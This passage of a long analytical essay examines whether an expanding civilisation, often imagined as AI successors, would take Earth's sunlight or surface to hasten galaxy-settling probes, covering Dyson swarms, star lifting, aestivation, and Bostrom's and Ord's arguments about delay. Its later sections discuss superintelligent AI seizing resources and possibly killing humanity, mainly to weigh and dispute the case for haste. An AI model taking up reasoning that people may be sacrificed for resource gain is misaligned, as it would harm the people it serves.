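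Pointing the swarm's radiators away from Earth could avoid this. A flat radiator gives off no heat in the direction of its edges, so radiators lying parallel to the plane of Earth's orbit would send most of their heat north and south. A ring-shaped mirror between Earth and the swarm could also block the heat, with a hole in the middle to let sunlight through. At 1.5 million km from Earth, where a spacecraft can keep pace with the planet fairly easily, the mirror would have to be about 1.3 million km across to hide the whole swarm.

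That is enormous, but it is only 0.003% of the swarm's area. The factories would make that much sheet in about 12 minutes at their average rate over the last four and a half months of the build. Sparing Earth would therefore take longer than leaving a gap, but still minutes rather than years.

### Mirrors and lamps

*What percent of the sun would a Dyson Sphere cover?* also raises the possibility that an AI system kind enough to leave Earth alone could redirect sunlight to it with little effort. It could, but the Sun's size is a problem for mirrors, as it is for the gap. No mirror can make the Sun's surface look brighter than it is, so to give normal daylight the mirrors would have to fill as much of the sky as the Sun does now. If they sat at the edges of the swarm as seen from Earth, they would need about 0.003% of its area. This is about twice the area of the moving patch, so the only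 advantage of mirrors is that no collector has to move out of the way.

Artificial light would use less energy because lasers can be aimed at Earth alone. At the preprint's efficiency of one-third, replacing all of Earth's sunlight would take about 1.4 billionths of the Sun's output, equivalent to 0.03 milliseconds of the launch. The lasers could also supply only the colours that plants use, which would add less heat.

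Keeping people alive without the rest of the biosphere would take much less power. Yudkowsky points out that human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone. Growing their food takes far more, since crops turn only about 1 per cent of the light they receive into food energy, and the lamps lighting them waste some power. A rough total is 100 terawatts, which is five times what humanity uses today but less than a thousandth of the sunlight Earth catches.

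### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

A swarm outside Earth's orbit would not block Earth's sunlight, but it would surround Earth with warm collectors. Ian Marius Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, worked out what would happen if the collectors were ordinary solar cells. Peters told pv magazine that such a project is "absurd and comical" today but fun to think about.

Solar cells work badly when hot, which is a reason not to build close to the Sun. Peters finds that a complete sphere at Earth's distance would reach about 400 kelvin and be at most 25 per cent efficient. Spheres inside Earth's orbit would either run too hot or block too much sunlight, according to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*. A complete swarm outside Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 kelvin.

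A simple energy balance gives similar results and shows how they change with distance. It adds the heat from a complete black swarm to the sunlight Earth already absorbs, assuming the swarm turns everything it captures into heat. One astronomical unit (AU) is the distance from Earth to the Sun.

| Swarm's distance from the Sun | Temperature of the swarm | Warming of Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 AU | 394 K | 155 K |
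| 2.13 AU | 270 K | 57 K |
| 5.2 AU (Jupiter's orbit) | 173 K | 13 K |
| 11 AU (beyond Saturn) | 119 K | 3 K |

The shell Freeman Dyson imagined would be cooler. *Making Habitable Worlds* (2023) describes it as made from Jupiter, about 1 AU from the Sun, and at a temperature of 200 to 300 kelvin. A smooth black shell would have to be 1.7 to 3.9 AU from the Sun to be that cool.

pv magazine reports Peters as concluding that a sphere beyond Earth's orbit would not endanger life. That is hard to square with 140 K of warming. His abstract is more careful: only a sphere beyond Earth's orbit *could* allow life to persist, and it would still warm the planet enough to require some system for controlling the temperature. On the simple balance, a complete swarm would have to be farther out than Saturn before the warming fell to about 3 K, and it would have some 800 times the area of one at Mercury's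 distance.

As a compromise, Peters proposes a partial swarm at 2.13 AU that covers 22 per cent of the sphere. It would turn 4 per cent of the Sun's output into electricity and warm Earth by less than 3 K, roughly the warming expected on the current climate path. If the panels radiated equally from both faces, the warming would be nearer 7 K, so the lower figure presumably depends on their black outer coating, which radiates heat away from Earth.

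This partial swarm would be almost as good for the launch as a complete one. It could power all the fusion probes in about 50 hours instead of six, and the 44-hour delay would put about one part in a trillion of the affectable universe out of reach. The material is a bigger obstacle. The panels need 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon, which is more than the mass of all Mercury's silicate rock, and only part of that rock is silicon. The builders would have to take apart something larger or use much thinner cells.

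A swarm that covers only part of the sphere at Mercury's distance avoids the shortage, and covering 1 per cent is enough to launch the probes within a month. If the collectors were spread evenly, they would block 1 per cent of Earth's sunlight and return a similar amount of energy as infrared, so the average temperature would barely change. If they never passed between Earth and the Sun, they would block no sunlight, but their infrared would add 2 or 3 watts per square metre, about as much as today's human-made greenhouse effect.

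### Upkeep

All of these arrangements need maintenance and control for as long as the swarm exists, which could be billions of years. Collectors must turn at the right moment, the ring-shaped mirror must hold its position, lasers must be replaced, and a swarm beyond Earth's orbit needs Peters's temperature control. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) points out that a swarm, unlike a solid shell, can be actively managed.

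According to *Welfare Biology and AI*, collectors in a neglected swarm would break down and drift, and the swarm would gradually begin to block the Sun. If 1 per cent of the collectors in a complete swarm failed and stayed in orbit without turning aside, Earth would lose about 1 per cent of its sunlight on average. A civilisation that still cared about Earth would have plenty of time to notice and clear away the failed collectors.

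## Collecting energy early and spending it late

The expansion of space is a reason to reach other galaxies early, but not to use them up early. Once probes have settled a galaxy, it still drifts out of Earth's reach, but the settlers drift with it, so they can use its matter at once or leave it for a trillion years. *Forecast for the Next Eon*, on how long intelligent beings could last in an accelerating universe, similarly argues that survival can be prolonged for a very long time, "but only if one starts early enough".

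A civilisation can't secure anything without using some energy to launch the probes. But the fusion launch takes six hours of the Sun's output, and the Sun will shine for billions of years afterwards. Any reason to keep collecting its light after the launch must be something other than the event horizon.

### Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them

One possible reason to collect energy early is that the Sun is burning its fuel whether or not anyone uses the energy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has lamented this waste of starlight, which adds a second source of time pressure alongside the loss of galaxies to cosmic expansion.

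The Sun has a little under five billion years left on the main sequence, the long stage in which a star fuses hydrogen in its core, so each year uses up roughly one part in 5 billion of what remains. A year's delay happens to put a similar share of the affectable universe, one part in 5.5 billion, out of reach. That loss is far larger in absolute terms because it is a share of the whole affectable universe rather than of one star.

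Estimates of stellar mass and starlight imply that stars together use up about one part in 17 billion of their fuel each year, a third of the fraction lost to expansion. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, estimate that the stars within range of a probe launched at 99 per cent of light speed have a mass of 1.9 × 10⁵⁰ kilograms, and that a typical star radiates about 0.07 per cent of its mass over its life. Ord puts the starlight of the whole affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, about half of which would come from the region that probe could reach.

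Even that probably overstates the loss from delay. A probe that leaves a year late arrives a year late, so the loss depends on how fast the stars are burning when it gets there. Most of the reachable galaxies are tens of billions of years away. By then, however promptly the probes leave, every Sun-like star that shines today will have burned out, and much of the remaining fuel will be in small red stars. By a common rule of thumb, a star with a fifth of the Sun's mass lasts about 560 billion years, so a year's delay wastes very little of its fuel.

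Ord concludes that the starlight lost before a civilisation arrives would be insignificant if the civilisation could get energy from mass by some better method than fusion, such as dropping matter into a black hole. The falling matter forms a hot disc that radiates 5.7 per cent of its mass as light, more than eighty times the fraction that a star radiates in its whole life. Sandberg and colleagues likewise say that fusion in stars is not a major waste if mass can be converted into energy. But nobody knows how to do this on such a scale, and no known black hole is anywhere near the Sun.

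### Taking gas off the Sun

A Dyson swarm catches light that would otherwise be wasted, but it doesn't make the Sun burn more slowly. To save fuel, a civilisation would have to remove gas from the star, a process David Criswell popularised in 1985 as star lifting. In one version, mirrors focus sunlight on a small patch of the Sun's surface until the gas there moves fast enough to escape. Fusion then slows because less weight presses on the core. The civilisation can store the gas or throw it away.

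Removing gas from the Sun gently would be good for Earth. The Sun is slowly brightening, and in one or two billion years it will make Earth too hot for life. Scoggins and Kipping (2022) calculated in *Lazarus Stars* that keeping Earth's sunlight constant would require removing about 2 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of gas a year, or 2 per cent of the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres.

How long this extends the Sun's life depends on where the gas goes:

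- If it stays inside Earth's orbit, the orbit doesn't change, and the Sun has to stay exactly as bright as it is now. Its main-sequence life grows from 10 billion years to about 20 billion.
- If it leaves the solar system, the Sun's pull weakens and Earth drifts outwards. The Sun can then brighten slightly, so the lifting can go more slowly, and the Sun lasts about 16 billion years.

The energy needed is between 0.03 and 3 per cent of the Sun's output, depending on the method.

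A newer simulation gave much less encouraging results for the fuel. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, modelled removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year from the Sun, about 13 per cent of its mass in all. This delayed the end of the main sequence only from 4.7 to 5.1 billion years from now, but kept Earth in the habitable zone for 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion.

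The two results differ partly because Scoggins and Kipping didn't simulate a star losing gas. They used models of ordinary stars, treating a Sun reduced to 90 per cent of its mass as if it were a star born at that mass. They warn that the real core would contain more fusion products and that a more careful analysis should allow for this. Harry tracks the core directly, so his figure for the Sun's lifetime seems more reliable. On that figure, gentle lifting protects Earth well but is a poor way to save fuel.

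Saving much fuel would require more drastic lifting. Scoggins and Kipping consider reducing the Sun to a red dwarf with a tenth of its present mass. Such a star lasts trillions of years, and if the civilisation fed the stored gas back in and took the waste out, the supply might last 50 trillion. They suggest removing gas ten times faster than in the gentle plan, which would use up to a third of the Sun's output at first and take about nine billion years. Even if all of the Sun's output went into the work, lifting most of its mass would take tens of millions of years, so lifting can't contribute to an early launch.

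A star of that mass gives off about a thousandth as much light as the Sun, so Earth would cool to around −220°C if it stayed where it is. To get its present amount of light, it would have to orbit only about 5 million kilometres from the star.

Alternatively, Earth could be lit artificially. It catches so little of the Sun's light that one year of solar output would supply it for 2.2 billion years. Harry suggests fusing hydrogen and helium from the giant planets and beaming the energy to Earth as artificial sunlight. He estimates that they hold enough fuel to light Earth for 9.1 quadrillion years, while the Sun would emit the same amount of energy in about four million. A civilisation that wanted to preserve Earth and save fuel might therefore want to extinguish the Sun.

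### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues offer a different reason for saving energy: the same amount may achieve more later. To explain why we see no aliens, they suggest that old civilisations have already spread out, secured their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot season.

The argument relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information:

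*E* = *kT* ln 2.

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that receive the heat. A computer can in principle do most of its work reversibly, without erasing anything. But it still has to correct errors and clear memory for new use, which erases bits. So over a long enough time, the available energy limits how much computing anyone can do.

The sky is the coldest environment available. The radiation left over from the early universe is now at 2.7 kelvin, and it cools as space expands. In about 1.4 trillion years, its temperature will fall below that of the faint glow from the event horizon, 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and waiting longer will gain nothing. The ratio of the two temperatures is the famous multiplier, 10³⁰. By this estimate, the mass-energy of Earth alone, used then, would power more computation than the mass-energy of the whole observable universe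 would today.

Sandberg and colleagues don't expect anyone to get the full multiplier. At the lowest temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They describe a system at 10⁻⁸ kelvin as more realistic. The sky will be that cold in about 270 billion years, and a joule could then still erase about 270 million times as many bits as it can now.

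### The reply

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that the physics doesn't support waiting. They object that Sandberg and colleagues assume the disorder from erased bits must go into the sky, when it could go somewhere else.

Take a hot object and a cold one. Heat flowing between them can drive an engine, and the engine can move the disorder out of a computer's memory and into the colder object. This keeps working until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits they can erase is

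*N* = (*S*max − *S*) ÷ ln 2,

where *S* is their present disorder, or entropy, measured in units of *k*, and *S*max is the most they could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the formula. The resource being spent is the gap between *S* and *S*max, called negentropy, and one bit of it erases one bit of error today or in a trillion years. Our universe is full of things at different temperatures, so it has plenty of negentropy to spend now.

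Waiting pays only in special circumstances. The civilisation must already control all the matter it can reach, and it must have used that matter until everything is at one temperature. Then the only difference left to exploit is the one between the matter and the sky. If the matter has a constant heat capacity *C* and a temperature *T*ᵣ, the number of bits it can still erase is

*N* = *C*/(*k* ln 2) × (*T*ᵣ/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*ᵣ/*T*)).

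If *T*ᵣ is 100 kelvin, the bracket is about 32 with the sky at 2.7 kelvin and about 4 × 10³¹ with the sky at its final temperature. So the full multiplier of 10³⁰ still applies, but only to leftovers at the very end. Bennett and colleagues aren't sure that it applies even then in a realistic universe, because heat exchange with the sky becomes very slow and no insulation is perfect.

The reply also changes the advice about the present. It adds a reason to seize matter early, even cold and inert matter, because a civilisation could use it to enclose part of the sky's radiation and run engines against that radiation as it would against any other object. It also counts against releasing waste heat into the open sky while the sky is still warm, which Bennett and colleagues compare to eating the seed corn. An ordinary Dyson swarm does this through its radiators, as does every untouched star.

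### Moving stars inwards

Another way to secure energy is to bring it home. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that an advanced civilisation would enclose distant stars in Dyson swarms and use their own light to push them towards the centre before expansion carried them off. If a fraction *η* of a star's light goes into its motion, its speed after a time *t* is

*v* = √(2*ηLt*/*M*),

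where *L* is its luminosity and *M* its mass. For a star like the Sun and perfect efficiency, this comes to 1.2 per cent of light speed after a billion years.

The best stars to collect have between 20 and 100 per cent of the Sun's mass. Heavier stars burn out on the way, and lighter ones are too dim to outrun the expansion. The civilisation could collect suitable stars out to about 160 million light years if nothing travels faster than 10 per cent of light speed, or about 65 million light years if the limit is 1 per cent. Hooper estimates that in the faster case the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight in 30 billion years as it would otherwise.

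In practice, the higher speed limit applies to the outward trip. By Hooper's formula, a star like the Sun would reach only about 4 per cent of light speed if it accelerated for its entire main-sequence life. Hooper leaves the method of propulsion to the advanced civilisation. Reflecting the starlight in one direction would add about 20 kilometres per second over a billion years, which is far too little, so the engine would have to expel some of the star's mass.

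*Securing Fuel for Our Frigid Cosmic Future* (2018) suggests the easier plan of travelling to a rich cluster of galaxies, such as Virgo or Coma, which gravity has already gathered together. A sphere 160 million light years in radius is only about a millionth of the affectable universe, so a civilisation willing to use energy wherever it finds it would do much better to settle distant galaxies and leave their stars in place. Hooper's plan suits a civilisation that wants a great deal of energy in one place, for a project whose parts must communicate with each other.

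### What this means for the Sun

The cosmic event horizon is the only reason to collect the Sun's light as soon as possible, and that reason no longer applies once the last probe leaves. Even with 500-tonne replicators, the launch would use only about a millionth of the Sun's main-sequence output.

The Sun's burning of its fuel is a weaker reason to collect sunlight early. It applies only if the civilisation has a good use for the energy at the time, since only a tiny part of it could be stored. If the civilisation would rather use the energy later, it should lift gas off the Sun to save its fuel, and the aestivation argument also supports this. Bennett and colleagues' reply implies that it doesn't matter when the energy is used, but it still supports stopping waste. Hooper's proposal doesn't apply to the Sun, which is already in the Local Group and doesn't need to be moved.

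So either a thrifty or a hasty civilisation could deprive Earth of sunlight, though the thrifty one would take millions of years to do it. Neither would gain much, because the affectable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, with an average of half the Sun's mass. A civilisation that left the Sun alone permanently after launching its probes would forgo about the same share of that stellar matter as it would lose by delaying the launch by a third of a millisecond.

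## From lost galaxies to a claim on what humans need

A civilisation that left Earth and its sunlight alone would lose very little, but physics can't say whether it ought to accept even that. Getting from receding galaxies to a claim on Earth takes five premises:

1. The more resources a civilisation reaches, the better the outcome, in strict proportion.
2. An earlier launch reaches more resources.
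3. Using Earth's matter, surface or sunlight makes the launch earlier.
4. No cheaper step gains the same time.
5. The gain outweighs what existing people lose.

The second and third premises are physical, and the first and fifth are moral. The fourth is both, because engineers could work out how much time each step saves, but which step requires the smallest sacrifice depends on what one minds giving up.

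Premise 2 holds if the expansion of space keeps accelerating, in which case a year's delay puts one part in 5.5 billion of the affectable universe out of reach. Premise 3 is false for Earth's matter, because other bodies can supply material more easily. It is also false for Earth's sunlight if the probes have little mass, because they can all leave before the swarm noticeably dims the Sun. It may be true for Earth's surface, since letting factories overheat the planet could save from a few days to a few years. A saving of one month, close to Christiano's guess, is a reasonable figure for testing the moral premises.

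Premise 4 is also doubtful, though this helps Earth less than one might hope. A speed gain of 2 centimetres per second makes up for a year's delay, so about 1.5 millimetres per second makes up for a month's. For probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed, the extra energy would lengthen the launch by a few millionths of a second. A civilisation that wanted to reach a month's worth of extra galaxies with the fewest resources would therefore increase the probes' speed before it used Earth. But a civilisation that wants every galaxy it can get will increase the speed and also use Earth to save the month. The extra speed spares Earth only if the civilisation can't do both, or wants only a certain number of galaxies.

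### Lives lost per second

The best-known estimate of what delay costs comes from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom counts people instead of galaxies, and he looks only at the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxy groups and clusters around our own. His calculation has three inputs:

- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second.
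- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, or fewer.

One star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated human minds, and the supercluster could run 10³⁸. If each mind lives for a century, a century's delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Many people doubt that a simulated mind would be a person, so he also gives a figure for biological humans. With 10¹⁰ of them around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than ten trillion lives. He mentions Milan Ćirković's much higher estimate of 10⁴⁶ lives a century, but thinks it unsuitable as a lower bound because it assumes that a civilisation could make productive use of every bit of order the supercluster is losing. No known technology comes close to doing this.

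The moral assumptions behind these numbers amount to a careful version of premise 1. The first is that the lives would be worth living, which Bostrom considers a weak assumption because most people think that current lives are. The second is that one person's welfare doesn't count for less because many others are also happy, and the third is that welfare counts equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom doesn't need the last two to hold fully. If diversity is part of what matters, for example, each extra person may add less of it, but he thinks the conclusion survives as long as a significant part of value keeps growing with the number of people. He also thinks that the argument can tolerate some discounting of the future.

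That tolerance may be reasonable for the nearby supercluster, but it doesn't extend to the galaxies that expansion takes away. By the standard expansion equation, even light leaving today would need about 400 billion years to reach the galaxies that a year's delay puts out of reach, because they lie at the edge of the affectable universe and the last stretch takes the longest. If a good lost one part in a billion of its value for each year it lay in the future, the value of those galaxies would shrink by a factor of more than 10¹⁷⁰. Anyone who discounts the future at a steady rate, however low, can more or less ignore them.

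Bostrom's loss also differs in kind from Ord's. A one-second delay loses a second of use of the supercluster's stars, not a measurable share of the stars themselves to expansion. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains that whether this matters depends on how the future ends. If something external, such as the stars burning out, fixes the end date, a civilisation that gets ahead by a year gains an extra year at its best. But if the end comes when the civilisation has used up its own resources, getting ahead by a year also brings the end forward by a year, so there is no extra year.

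A civilisation that can only collect starlight as stars emit it is in the first situation. One that can put stars out and store their fuel is mostly in the second, because if it starts late it loses only the fuel that burned in the meantime, about one part in 17 billion a year. Bostrom's estimate of potential lives lost per second of delay is therefore fair only if nobody can store the stars' fuel. Galaxies that expansion has carried out of reach are lost even to a civilisation that can store fuel, so they are a better argument for haste.

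### Why Bostrom chose safety

Bostrom argues that someone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should work on safety rather than speed, though he says that 10²⁹ lives a second looks like a case for the greatest possible hurry. By safety he means the chance that space is settled at all.

A graph from Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* shows why. Its curve is the value of civilisation at each moment, and the area under the curve is the value of the whole future. A delay removes a strip as wide as the delay, while extinction removes everything to the right of the day it happens. If the settled future would last a billion years, making it one percentage point more likely is worth 1 per cent of a billion years, or 10 million years of delay. Bostrom says "over 10 million" because galaxies last for billions of years.

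The loss to expansion gives an even longer figure. Ord calculates that the affectable universe would take 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. Raising the chance of success by one percentage point can increase the expected value by more than 1 per cent. If the chance is now 50 per cent, raising it to 51 increases the expected value by 2 per cent, which would justify waiting about 110 million years.

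The general rule for a short delay is that it pays if

Δ*p*/*p* + Δ*q*/*q* > Δ*t*/(5.5 billion years),

where *p* is the chance of success, *q* is the quality of what the civilisation does with each galaxy, Δ*t* is the delay, and Δ*p* and Δ*q* are the improvements that the delay makes possible. A year's wait therefore needs an improvement of only about one part in 5 billion. Ord says that waiting even tens of millions of years might not matter much, proportionally speaking, if the time produced a perceptible improvement.

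The reference entry on astronomical waste at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, compares the two losses over a decade. Failing to use the universe might lose a billionth of all attainable value. A 0.1 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe in the same decade loses a thousandth, a million times as much. The entry bases its first figure on the age of the universe, not on dark energy. The universe is roughly 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect its contents to spoil by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. This is a rough guess, but it gives some reason to think a better theory of dark energy wouldn't overturn the comparison.

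In *The precipice* (2020), Ord rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because the loss that matters is the relative one, the same reason he gives in his paper on the affectable universe.

### Counting stars and counting shares

Treating the relative loss as the one that matters needs a justification, because the case against Earth seems strong in absolute terms. The table uses the low end of Ord's range, 10²¹ stars in the affectable universe.

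| | Stars | Share of all stars within reach |
|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | 1 | 1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A millisecond's delay | 6 | 6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| A second's delay | 5,800 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| A month's delay | 15 billion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| A year's delay | 180 billion | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A supporter of haste will point to the first two rows, where a delay of less than a millisecond loses as much as everything humans have ever depended on. On this view, if sparing all that delays expansion by even a second, it loses far more than it saves. An opponent will point to the right-hand column, where a month's delay loses 0.0000000015 per cent of what is within reach, which nobody would notice in any other context.

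The figures on the left and right express the same facts, since each one on the left is its counterpart on the right multiplied by 10²¹. One side compares the delay with the Solar System and the other compares it with everything, and both calculations are correct.

For many decisions, it makes no difference whether we count stars or shares of the total. Suppose a civilisation must choose between launching now and launching later with a better chance of success. Dividing the value of both options by the same number can't change which is larger, so both ways of counting favour the same option. Bostrom's and Ord's case for patience therefore also works on a strict total view, the view that an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it.

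The columns give different impressions only in comparison with something that isn't a share of the cosmos, such as the lives of the eight billion people on Earth. Next to those lives, 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ looks negligible, but fifteen billion stars is nearly two for every person alive. At Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁰ humans per star, those stars could support almost 20 billion people in every generation for each person now on Earth.

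Someone who holds a strict total view has to count all of them. They are a tiny fraction of the people who could live elsewhere, but a lost galaxy would have held just as many people in a smaller universe, so the small fraction does not refute premise 5 by itself. That would take another moral claim, and there are at least two candidates. Perhaps value levels off as resources grow, so that the last few billion stars add hardly anything, in which case premise 1 is false. Or perhaps a decision should give weight to several moral views at once, and when an outcome satisfies one of them almost completely, the remaining shortfall matters little.

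Bostrom has used reasoning of the second kind himself. Haggstrom (2014) quotes a passage from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* about turning the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Simulating existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die. Bostrom suggests setting aside a small preserve, say the Milky Way, for human needs. That would still leave a hundred billion galaxies for pleasure, a good he calls nearly as great "in fractional terms".

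By Ord's lower count of galaxies, setting one aside loses about as much as a four-month delay. Someone who cared only about the total amount of pleasure would still want the Milky Way too. But most people care about pleasure and also about something else, and the compromise appeals to them.

### What haste could cost on the total view

The five premises leave out the risk of acting in haste, which matters a great deal on the total view. They assume that the civilisation is equally likely to succeed whether or not it spares Earth.

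If overheating Earth brings the launch forward by a month, the gain is 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the value at stake. The gain disappears if the same step lowers the chance of success by one part in 66 billion, which is roughly the chance of a fair coin landing heads 36 times in a row. It is hard to see how anyone could be confident that the added risk is smaller than that. The young space industry might still need a factory on Earth after the civilisation had ruined the planet. People might fight back. Engineers working in a hurry might design a self-copying machine with a flaw that every copy inherits. The same threshold applies to the quality of the future. If studying something on Earth would improve the rest of the future by one part in 66 billion, destroying it to save a month would be a mistake.

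The total view might still not favour Earth. The AI successors, if they were in charge, might conclude that leaving humans alive was the bigger risk. Their reason would then be the danger humans posed, not the receding galaxies. As Bostrom says, even the slightest effect on the probability of success outweighs the effect on timing. With only a month at stake, the lost galaxies could decide the question only if the risks on each side were almost exactly equal.

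A supporter of haste can argue that Ord's trades justify waiting only when the wait brings some benefit, such as faster craft, a safer launch, or a better civilisation afterwards. The delay from moving factories into space to keep Earth livable has no such benefit. If AI successors had already taken every useful precaution and invented everything they were likely to invent, waiting an extra month would save Earth but achieve nothing else, and it would put 15 billion stars out of reach. This argument works on a strict total view. It is consistent with Ord's arithmetic and Bostrom's preference for safety, and it doesn't depend on treating a large number as a large share.

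However, the argument depends on several conditions. The risks have to match to within one part in 66 billion, and dark energy has to behave as assumed for some 400 billion years. The lost galaxies must also be unclaimed, and Bostrom warns that the larger the region one considers, the less certain it is that another civilisation won't reach parts of it first. Delay puts the outermost galaxies out of reach, and those are where the probes would arrive last, leaving the most time for another civilisation to get there first. Each of these doubts lowers the expected gain, though none reduces it to zero. Better astronomy won't help someone who grants all the conditions and still finds the conclusion intolerable, so they will have to reject premise 1 or premise 5.

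### Who wastes the Sun?

Another argument for taking Earth's sunlight, which doesn't involve probes, is that unused energy is wasted. *Astronomical Waste* opens with suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" while usable energy runs down everywhere. By that standard, humans seem to have wasted sunlight for their whole history, since they have captured almost none of the Sun's output.

But nearly all of that waste happens away from Earth. The solar energy that misses Earth every second equals what Earth receives in about 70 years. A civilisation that collected only the light that misses Earth would prevent all but one part in 2.2 billion of the waste, though it would prevent slightly less if it left a simple gap in its swarm of collectors.

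Earth's share of the Sun's light is also the hardest to call wasted, because Earth is the only place the Sun heats that is known to be inhabited.

A more careful critic could say that humans use their share of sunlight badly. Earth receives about 20 megawatts of sunlight per person, while a human body runs on 100 watts. By Bostrom's figures for computing, Earth's sunlight could run more than 4 × 10¹⁵ simulated minds, about half a million for each living human. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider digital minds with "superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence". If such minds are possible, someone who holds a strict total view will find it difficult to explain why Earth should keep its sunlight.

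But this is now a claim that somebody else could use the light better, which would be just as true if no galaxy ever went out of reach. The digital minds could have the other 2.2 billion shares of the Sun's light, and adding Earth's share would increase their numbers by less than a billionth. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a similar practical compromise. A world with vast numbers of digital minds would produce far more than one without them, so a division of its resources might be acceptable both to them and to humans. The summary leaves open whether aiming for that outcome would be morally permissible.

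### Giving existing people special weight

Premise 5 looks very different on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody. The people who would have lived in a lost galaxy never exist, so the loss isn't bad for them.

Bostrom argues in *Astronomical Waste* that a person-affecting view could make speed more urgent. If there is even a 1 per cent chance that some people now alive will survive long enough to enjoy the resources of space, the benefit to them could be enormous, and every year of delay means that more of them die before they can. On this view, one has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of people dying of old age, whereas on the total view safety should always take priority over speed.

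He develops the case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which is about when to launch an AI system far more capable than humans. About 170,000 people die every day. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without such a system. If the launch succeeds, suppose that better medicine holds everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, then launching raises life expectancy when

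(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to about 33 per cent. Bostrom then allows for the fact that waiting can make the system safer. Unless the risk starts very high and safety work is slow, the best delay in his model is usually less than ten years.

Haggstrom criticizes this conclusion in *Full speed ahead*. He treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. In a comment on the forum version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, though he thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view.

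Even taken at face value, the paper gives no reason to sacrifice Earth for an earlier launch of probes. About five million people die in an ordinary month, which is a powerful reason to develop better medicine quickly. But medicine for a few billion patients doesn't need the Sun's whole output, let alone another galaxy. Once that medicine is available, existing people lose next to nothing if the probes leave a month late. If they divided up every star within reach, each person would get about 120 billion, and the month's delay would reduce each share by two stars. Overheating the planet to avoid that loss would kill the people who were supposed to benefit, unless they had all moved somewhere safe beforehand.

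Someone could also count future people but give existing people extra weight. If the month's lost stars could have supported almost 20 billion people for each person alive today, then even counting each living person a million times over would still heavily favour haste. With simulated minds, the weight needed to protect Earth would be 10^15 times larger. Any fixed weight large enough to protect Earth would therefore mean that future people hardly counted in most other decisions. A limit on how much extra galaxies can add to the value of the future would protect Earth without that side effect, but it would mean giving up premise 1. Someone who believes people have a right not to be killed for the benefit of others would reject premise 5 whatever the numbers are.

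## Why a small delay might still not be accepted

If sparing Earth delays the expansion by a month, about one part in 66 billion of the affectable universe goes out of reach. Whether sparing Earth is worth that loss is a moral question, but what happens to Earth depends on whoever controls the industry. Most writers on the subject have AI successors in mind, though much of their reasoning would apply to any expanding power. Such a power might not care about Earth, might care but fear that a rival would overtake it, or might be impatient for reasons unrelated to galaxies. Ordinary business could also make Earth unlivable without anyone ever making a decision about it.

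### The billionaire's $77

Some supporters of rapid AI development argue that Earth would be safe from superintelligent AI because the Solar System is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that having vast resources doesn't make anyone willing to give up even a small part of them. Giving up Earth's sunlight would be like the French billionaire Bernard Arnault giving up $77, and he won't send a stranger that much just because he can afford it.

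One argument that humans could pay for their sunlight rests on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is worse at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Sylvania makes only hot dogs and swaps 15 of them for 30 buns, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

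Comparative advantage shows that two countries do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that one gains more by trading than by taking the other's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but it wasn't always worth feeding them. To get sunlight through trade, humans would have to use it to make something that an AI system valued more than anything it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

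A commenter under the essay objects that seizure has disadvantages too, because people fight back and other AI systems may distrust one that preys on the weak. Since the gain is such a small share of the total, even a small disadvantage could outweigh it. Others counter that a sufficiently advanced AI system could kill everyone before anyone had time to respond.

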